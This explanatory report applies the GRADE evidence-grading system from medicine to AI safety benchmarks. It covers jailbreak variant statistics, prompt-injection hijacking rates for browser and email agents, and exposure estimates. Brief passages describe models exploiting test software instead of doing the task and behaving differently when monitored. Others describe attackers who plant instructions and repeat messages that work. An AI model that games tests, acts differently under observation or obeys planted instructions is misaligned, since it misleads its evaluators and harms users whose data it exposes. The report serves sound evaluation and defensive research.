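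Both measures depend on which variants the researchers include. Adding useless variants lowers the mean, which raises the Variant Sensitivity Measure. In the bijection test on Mistral, the six most successful variants left all 26 letters of the alphabet unchanged, so they did not encode the request. The paper still counts them as part of the attack. Among these six variants alone, the mean is 65.7% and the Variant Sensitivity Measure falls from 0.80 to 0.19. Among the 30 variants that do use a code, the best success rate is 28%, so the headline figure of 81% is weak evidence of how well the code works.

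Union Coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeds, rises with the number of attempts, even if the variants are interchangeable. With three rounds of rewriting, the three PAIR templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts against Mistral. At least one template succeeded on 88% of prompts, less than the 93% expected if their successes were independent. So the templates didn't complement each other any better than chance. To find out whether variety helps an attacker, someone would have to compare using all three templates with using the best one three times.

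The experiments cover only two attacks and three small open models. Still, reporting the rate for every variant takes little extra work once the tests are finished, and it lets readers calculate whichever summary they need. The same issue arises when developers report chemical and biological tests. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for representative statistics, such as the mean and maximum, and for the number of runs, so that readers can tell whether one score came from many tries.

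### Registering tests and running the missing ones

Medical reviewers can check trial registers for missing results. They can also include only studies registered before their results existed. Page and colleagues explain that this reduces reporting bias but also precision, because there may be only a few such studies.

A developer could do something similar by publishing a list of benchmarks, set-ups and numbers of runs before testing a new model, then reporting a result or an explanation for every entry. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what evidence would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends publicly registering examples of results that would indicate a substantial rise in risk. It also suggests that developers show an independent party details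 that are too sensitive to publish, so that the party can publicly confirm that the testing was sound.

Few people seem to register their evaluation plans yet. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a benchmark's registration, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the project may have missed some links. Developers can also get around registration by testing a model privately before they register anything. Investigators don't always report what they planned to measure, as the 67 medical trials show, but a public plan lets outsiders see what is missing.

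If a model is still available, the most direct remedy is to run the missing test. A review team with a limited budget should start with the missing results that could change its conclusion. It should also rerun a random sample of the results that developers did report, with the set-up it used for the missing tests. Otherwise it can't tell whether a poor new score means that the developer hid a bad result or that the team's set-up lowers every model's score. The team should publish all its reruns, including those that confirm the developer's figures, so that it doesn't add a reporting bias of its own.

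## How certain a conclusion about model risk can be

Even when a review combines its results correctly, the email company may be unsure how far to rely on the conclusion. Medical reviewers assess this with GRADE, a system for grading the certainty of evidence. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization.

### How GRADE works

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. As Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain, evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies of treatments normally starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the level:

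1. Risk of bias: the studies' methods may have distorted their results.
2. Inconsistency: the results differ and the reviewers can't explain why.
3. Indirectness: the studies answer a somewhat different question.
4. Imprecision: there are too few data to rule out a different conclusion.
5. Reporting bias: unfavourable results may be missing.

A serious problem lowers the grade by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two. The final grade determines how reviewers word the conclusion. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews, gives the usual phrases. Reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk at high certainty, "probably" reduces it at moderate certainty, and "may" reduce it at low certainty. At very low certainty, they write that the effects are very uncertain.

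Reviewers grade each conclusion separately, so the same data can support one conclusion better than another. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for pneumonia. Trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval of 6 to 52 fewer. The interval excludes zero, so reviewers need not lower their certainty that the drugs prevent some deaths. But they do lower their certainty, for imprecision, that the drugs prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, because the interval includes smaller benefits.

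If the 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 were independent, they are enough to conclude that fewer than 5% of such attacks succeed, but not that fewer than 1% do.

### Where benchmark results should start

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty because chance decides who gets the treatment. Otherwise, doctors might give a drug mainly to healthier patients, who would have done better anyway. Benchmarks have no equivalent step and don't need one to prevent this bias, because testers can give two models the same prompts, and a failure rate for one model involves no comparison.

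If testers drew prompts at random from all the prompts a model will receive in use, the failure rate they measured would apply to that use, within sampling error. Benchmark developers can almost never do this. Instead, they write prompts, collect them from the internet or generate them with another model.

Medical questions about how often something happens are a closer parallel than drug trials. *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis* (Iorio, Spencer et al., 2015) extended GRADE to the rates of events in broad groups of patients, and for such questions observational studies start at high certainty. *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment* also started at high certainty for studies that measured the accuracy of identification tools at a single point in time.

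Starting benchmark evidence at high certainty seems better than starting it at low, because reviewers then have to give a reason for every level they take away. Starting at low would protect readers from reviewers who overlook the evidence's weaknesses, but it would count unrepresentative prompts twice, once in the starting level and again as indirectness. The choice may matter less than it appears, because studies that start at high can still end up at low. Schünemann and colleagues allow non-randomised studies to start at high if reviewers assess them with a newer bias tool, but those studies normally lose two levels for the lack of randomisation.

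Nobody seems to have tested either starting point on benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban did rate their confidence in each study they reviewed, but they describe the ratings as "comparative aids rather than formal certainty grades".

### Bias, inconsistency, imprecision and missing results

Four of the five reasons need only small changes:

| Reason | When to lower certainty in a benchmark conclusion |
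|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Much of the evidence is at high risk, and correcting it could change the conclusion |
| Inconsistency | Tests of the same behaviour give different answers for no known reason |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval includes values on both sides of the threshold |
| Reporting bias | Missing results could change the conclusion, and someone had a reason to withhold them |

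Reviewers should look for reasons why results differ before they lower certainty for inconsistency. If hijacking rates differ because one tester switched the safeguards off, the review needs a separate conclusion for each setting. AgentHarm and InjecAgent test different behaviours, so disagreement between their results does not count as inconsistency.

When there is only one study, Schünemann and colleagues tell reviewers to record inconsistency as "none". For benchmarks, "only one result" would be more accurate, because a second benchmark often disagrees with the first.

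When testers observe no failures, the imprecision of the result depends on how many attempts they made. To rule out a failure rate above p at the 95% confidence level, they need about 3/p independent attempts without a failure. That means about 300 attempts for a limit of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 3 million for one in a million.

Bias can also make a conclusion more credible, if it would have pushed the result the other way. Schünemann and colleagues describe research that found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones. The for-profit hospitals probably had healthier patients, which should have lowered their death rates, so the finding is more credible. Similarly, a developer's report that its own model is easy to hijack is more believable because the developer has an interest in the model appearing safe.

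### Indirectness

*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between a review question and the best available evidence. The mismatch can occur in any of the question's four fields.

In medicine, reviewers seldom lower the certainty rating by a level because of a difference in the population, since a drug's relative effect is usually similar in different groups of patients. But Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks varied so much between a coding environment and a graphical interface that benchmark reviewers should assume a difference in set-up matters until someone shows that it doesn't.

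#### Test prompts and real use

AIR 2024 is a benchmark of harmful requests with risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Yu and colleagues point out that a language model wrote most of the prompts, with human review, and that each test ends after one exchange. Real users may work up to a harmful request over several messages or hide it in a story. The same label can also cover very different requests; in research that Yu and colleagues cite, prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into groups such as practical planning and fictional role-play.

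Real sessions also last longer. Li and colleagues cite a study in which refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the model had more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) to read. They also say that when an agent runs out of room for text, its software can summarise the earlier material and leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". An email agent that works all day could reach that point, but a benchmark that starts afresh with every item doesn't test what happens then.

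#### The tested model and the deployed product

The email company would use a complete product, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and any filters. Each of these can change after the test.

Guyatt and colleagues describe two similar medical cases. The World Health Organization recommended certain antibodies for COVID-19 after trials in 2020 and 2021 showed they saved lives. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies hardly worked against it. The guideline panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. New attacks can make old benchmark results obsolete in the same way.

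The other case is glucose monitors, which have changed so quickly that guideline authors must either exclude studies of obsolete devices or include them at lower certainty. Reviewers have the same choice when a developer replaces a model.

A product may also work differently once customers use it. In a trial with more than 84,000 people, an invitation to bowel cancer screening cut the risk of the disease by 18%, but many of those invited never went. For those who attended in Norway, the estimated reduction was 45%. The first figure is more useful to a government planning a screening programme, while the second is more useful to a person deciding whether to go. Similarly, testing a model with every safeguard on measures how it behaves when used as its developer intends, but a regulator may care more about how it behaves when customers switch the safeguards off.

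#### Behaviour under test and elsewhere

A model might behave differently when its input looks like a test. Ulurmak and Kurban mention experiments that compare a model's behaviour in monitored and unmonitored conditions. They also cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about models that exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of completing the intended task. They treat such cases as evidence that this behaviour occurs in particular set-ups, not as estimates of how common it is.

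An ordinary benchmark can't show whether a model behaves differently in real use, because all of its results come from tests. The most obvious danger is that a model will look safer than it is, but it could also look more dangerous, since it might recognise a staged blackmail scenario as fiction and play along. The best check would be to compare test results with records from real use, on inputs that are as similar as possible. Until someone has done that, reviewers should lower the certainty of a conclusion about everyday behaviour by at least one level.

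#### Scores and harm

Medical researchers often measure a surrogate, a substitute for the outcome that matters to patients. Guyatt and colleagues compare two surrogates for fractures in people with kidney disease. Calcium and phosphate in the blood are so distantly related to fractures that reviewers should lower their certainty in the evidence by two levels. Bone density may be a better predictor and may require lowering it by only one.

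Refusal rates are an indirect measure, like the blood tests. A refused request does no harm, but an answered one may also do none if the user was only curious or the answer was useless. A log showing customer data leaving the company is much closer to the outcome the company cares about.

Reviewers should ask whether all the mismatches together could plausibly change the conclusion, and lower the grade by two levels at most. If they took away a level for every mismatch they could list, no conclusion would be graded above very low.

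### Possible failures and rare failures

One sound result can show that a failure is possible. The medical equivalent is a bowel perforation during a colonoscopy. Healthy bowels almost never perforate on their own, so Schünemann and colleagues accept that a large series of representative patients can provide high-certainty evidence of the risk even without a comparison group.

If an agent sends a customer database to a stranger in a test, reviewers need to confirm which version was running, which safeguards were on, and that the log shows a real leak and not a mistake by the judge. Once they have confirmed this, the finding stands however many other attacks the agent resists.

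For example, Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 48–55% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks without any jailbreak. This shows that GPT-4o could carry out harmful tasks, though people can argue about whether those tasks are typical. It doesn't show how often users make such requests or how newer models respond to them.

Showing that a failure is rare takes far more evidence. In nine trials of compression stockings with 2,821 airline passengers, nobody developed a blood clot in the lungs. Statistically, that result rules out a risk above about 0.1%. Schünemann and colleagues say reviewers may rate such evidence as high-certainty if the researchers checked for clots properly.

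The evidence on stockings applies to future passengers because they will resemble the ones in the trials. If a model resisted 2,821 planted instructions, the same calculation would apply only to similar attacks. Real attackers can read about the benchmark and try a different kind of attack, and they can reuse any message that works.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a way to bring benchmark scores closer to real use:

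exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Prevalence is the share of users' messages that fall into a harmful category. Multiplying it by the share of those messages that the model doesn't refuse estimates the share of all messages that ask for that kind of content and aren't refused. This is useful because a model that refuses 90% of requests in each of two categories will produce more of the content that people request more often.

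Yu and colleagues apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024 and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two of the four published results don't follow from the formula:

| Category | Published refusal rate | Prevalence | Published exposure | Recalculated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
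| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The cause is fairly clear from the paper's appendix, although the mistake isn't mentioned there. In the appendix, Claude 3 Haiku refuses 80.6% of the requests for *sexual content* and 84.8% of those about *violence*. In the main table, the refusal rates and results of these two rows seem to be swapped, while the prevalences are in the right place. With the appendix's refusal rates, exposure is 0.0115 for sexual content, or about one message in 87, and 0.0012 for violence, or about one in 830. The same error appears in the main text, which gives the higher figure for violence.

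Yu and colleagues' method preserves the ranking of models, as they say, but only within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. The ranking can change when categories are combined. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of all AIR 2024 prompts and the small Llama 3 model refused 70.9%, but Llama refused more of the requests for sexual content, which are by far the most common of the four kinds. Llama's total exposure across the four kinds is therefore 1.4% of messages, and Claude's is 2.0%.

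#### What the formula leaves out

The formula is exact only if the model refuses real messages as often as it refuses benchmark prompts in the same category. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample of users, and its messages may also differ from AIR 2024's machine-written prompts. AIR 2024 also gives ambiguous responses half a point but doesn't count them as refusals, so the formula treats them as full exposures.

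Small samples add uncertainty. The self-harm refusal rates are consistent with a set of 90 prompts, two of which Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse. Its true failure rate on such prompts could be from about 0.3% to 8%, and the exposure estimate is uncertain by the same factor.

The formula also treats a crude joke and practical help with an attack as equal if they fall into the same category. Yu and colleagues bring in severity with a second calculation, which estimates what copyright violations might cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users:

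1. The service receives about 3.65 million queries a year.
2. About 1% of them use known jailbreak patterns. No figure exists for how many of these concern copyright, so the calculation treats them all as if they did.
3. GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6% of such requests.
4. About 0.2% of violations lead to a lawsuit, judging by the number of US lawsuits and takedown notices.
5. A typical award is $31,591.

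The product is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000 and call illustrative. This is probably too low for their inputs, because they use a "typical" award from the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. An expected cost should use the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull up. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost is closer to $180,000.

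Exposure figures can also mislead people who want to compare models. In a test of newer models, Yu and colleagues estimate that gpt-5.6-sol has about 14 times the "potential-harm burden" of claude-sonnet-5 in conversations with US teenagers about suicide attempts. But each model's responses fell below the benchmark's "Good" standard 12.5% of the time, and the burden per conversation is about a third lower for gpt-5.6-sol. Its total is higher because the calculation assigns ChatGPT 59% of use and Claude 3%. A health agency could use the total to decide which company to approach first, but it isn't a reason for a parent to choose one chatbot over the other.

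The gemini-3.6-flash row also needs checking. A 10% share should give about 7,800 conversations a month at the rate used for the other two models, but the table lists 14,000.

Adaptive attackers are the biggest gap in the email company's risk estimate. Suppose its agent receives 100 emails a year that contain planted instructions, and obeys 0.5% of them. The formula predicts one successful attack every two years. But if an attacker finds a message that works half the time and sends it 1,000 times, the agent would obey it about 500 times. Both numbers in the formula have changed, because the attacker chose the message and how many times to send it.

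### Two conclusions about one model

The email company's evidence about Claude Opus 4.8 shows how different two grades for the same model can be. Both rows below use results from Anthropic's browser tests, as reported by VentureBeat. The layout is shortened from GRADE's summary-of-findings table.

| Question | Result | Certainty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can planted instructions hijack Opus 4.8 as a browser agent without safeguards? | 31.5% of attempts succeeded | High | Planted instructions can hijack the agent |
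| Do at most 1% of attackers get customer data out of an email agent with safeguards on, if each sends ten emails? | No direct result; 0.5% of attempts to hijack the browser agent succeeded | Very low | It is very uncertain whether the agent meets the 1% limit |

The first conclusion keeps its high grade because it is narrow. It applies only to the set-up that Anthropic tested, so reviewers don't need to downgrade it for indirectness. It would be false only if every recorded success was a mistake, which is implausible at a rate of 31.5%. Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate that figure, but reviewers should still check it against the developer's own report before they publish.

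The second conclusion loses two levels for indirectness because Anthropic tested a browser agent, counted single attempts, and measured hijacking rather than the loss of customer data. The conclusion loses a third level for imprecision. Even for single attempts, a measured rate of 0.5% rules out a true rate above 1% only if the test included roughly a thousand independent attempts, and repeated attempts at the same scenario are not independent. A reviewer who could show that the test was large enough would take off only the first two levels, rate the certainty as low, and write that the agent "may" meet the limit.

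Very low certainty means that the company would be guessing whether it called the agent safe or dangerous. Guyatt and colleagues still prefer indirect evidence to none, and the browser result gives the company a reason to keep the safeguards on.

The company could get a better answer by testing its own agent. If 300 simulated attackers each sent ten emails and none got any data out, the company could rule out a success rate above 1% for attackers of that kind. The test would be more convincing if skilled people played the attackers and could change their approach after each failure. The company could keep the result current by repeating the test on each new model version with a different set of 300 attackers.

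### How official bodies and developers state certainty

Eriksson and colleagues list several places where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks, including its rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems and its classification of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The first two drafts of the Act's code of practice also named benchmarks as a way for developers of such models to assess risk. Eriksson and colleagues warn that these benchmarks are far from standardised.

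Classifying a model places it on one side of a threshold, and GRADE suits this kind of conclusion. Regulators could state how certain they are that the model belongs on that side, and why. No official body seems to have adopted GRADE or an equivalent for AI evaluations. The International AI Safety Report, which Yu and colleagues cite for its catalogue of harms ranging from bias to systemic risks, is a narrative review by experts.

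Developers mostly present their evidence in system cards, test by test. Ulurmak and Kurban accept a system card as an authoritative source on how the developer ran its tests, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

Benchmark researchers often mention uncertainty but are seldom specific about it. Yu and colleagues found some acknowledgment of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer, in 94% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, *Measuring what matters* found that only 16% of the benchmark articles it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

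Safety engineers also have a tradition of estimating how likely and how severe each kind of accident is. Yu and colleagues describe a version for AI, with likelihoods from one in ten to one in a trillion and harms from minor incidents to more than 500 million deaths. Critics object that such estimates are poor at capturing interactions between people, software and institutions, which often cause AI failures. Yu and colleagues reply that engineers in nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty, and that they use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add a safety margin.

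Benchmarks can't establish a likelihood as small as one in a trillion, because ruling out a higher risk would take about 3 trillion attempts without a failure. Such an estimate has to come largely from expert judgement or a theoretical model. A regulator who reads "one in a trillion" in a developer's risk assessment therefore also needs to know how certain the developer is. The developer could grade its certainty and give its reasons in a few lines.
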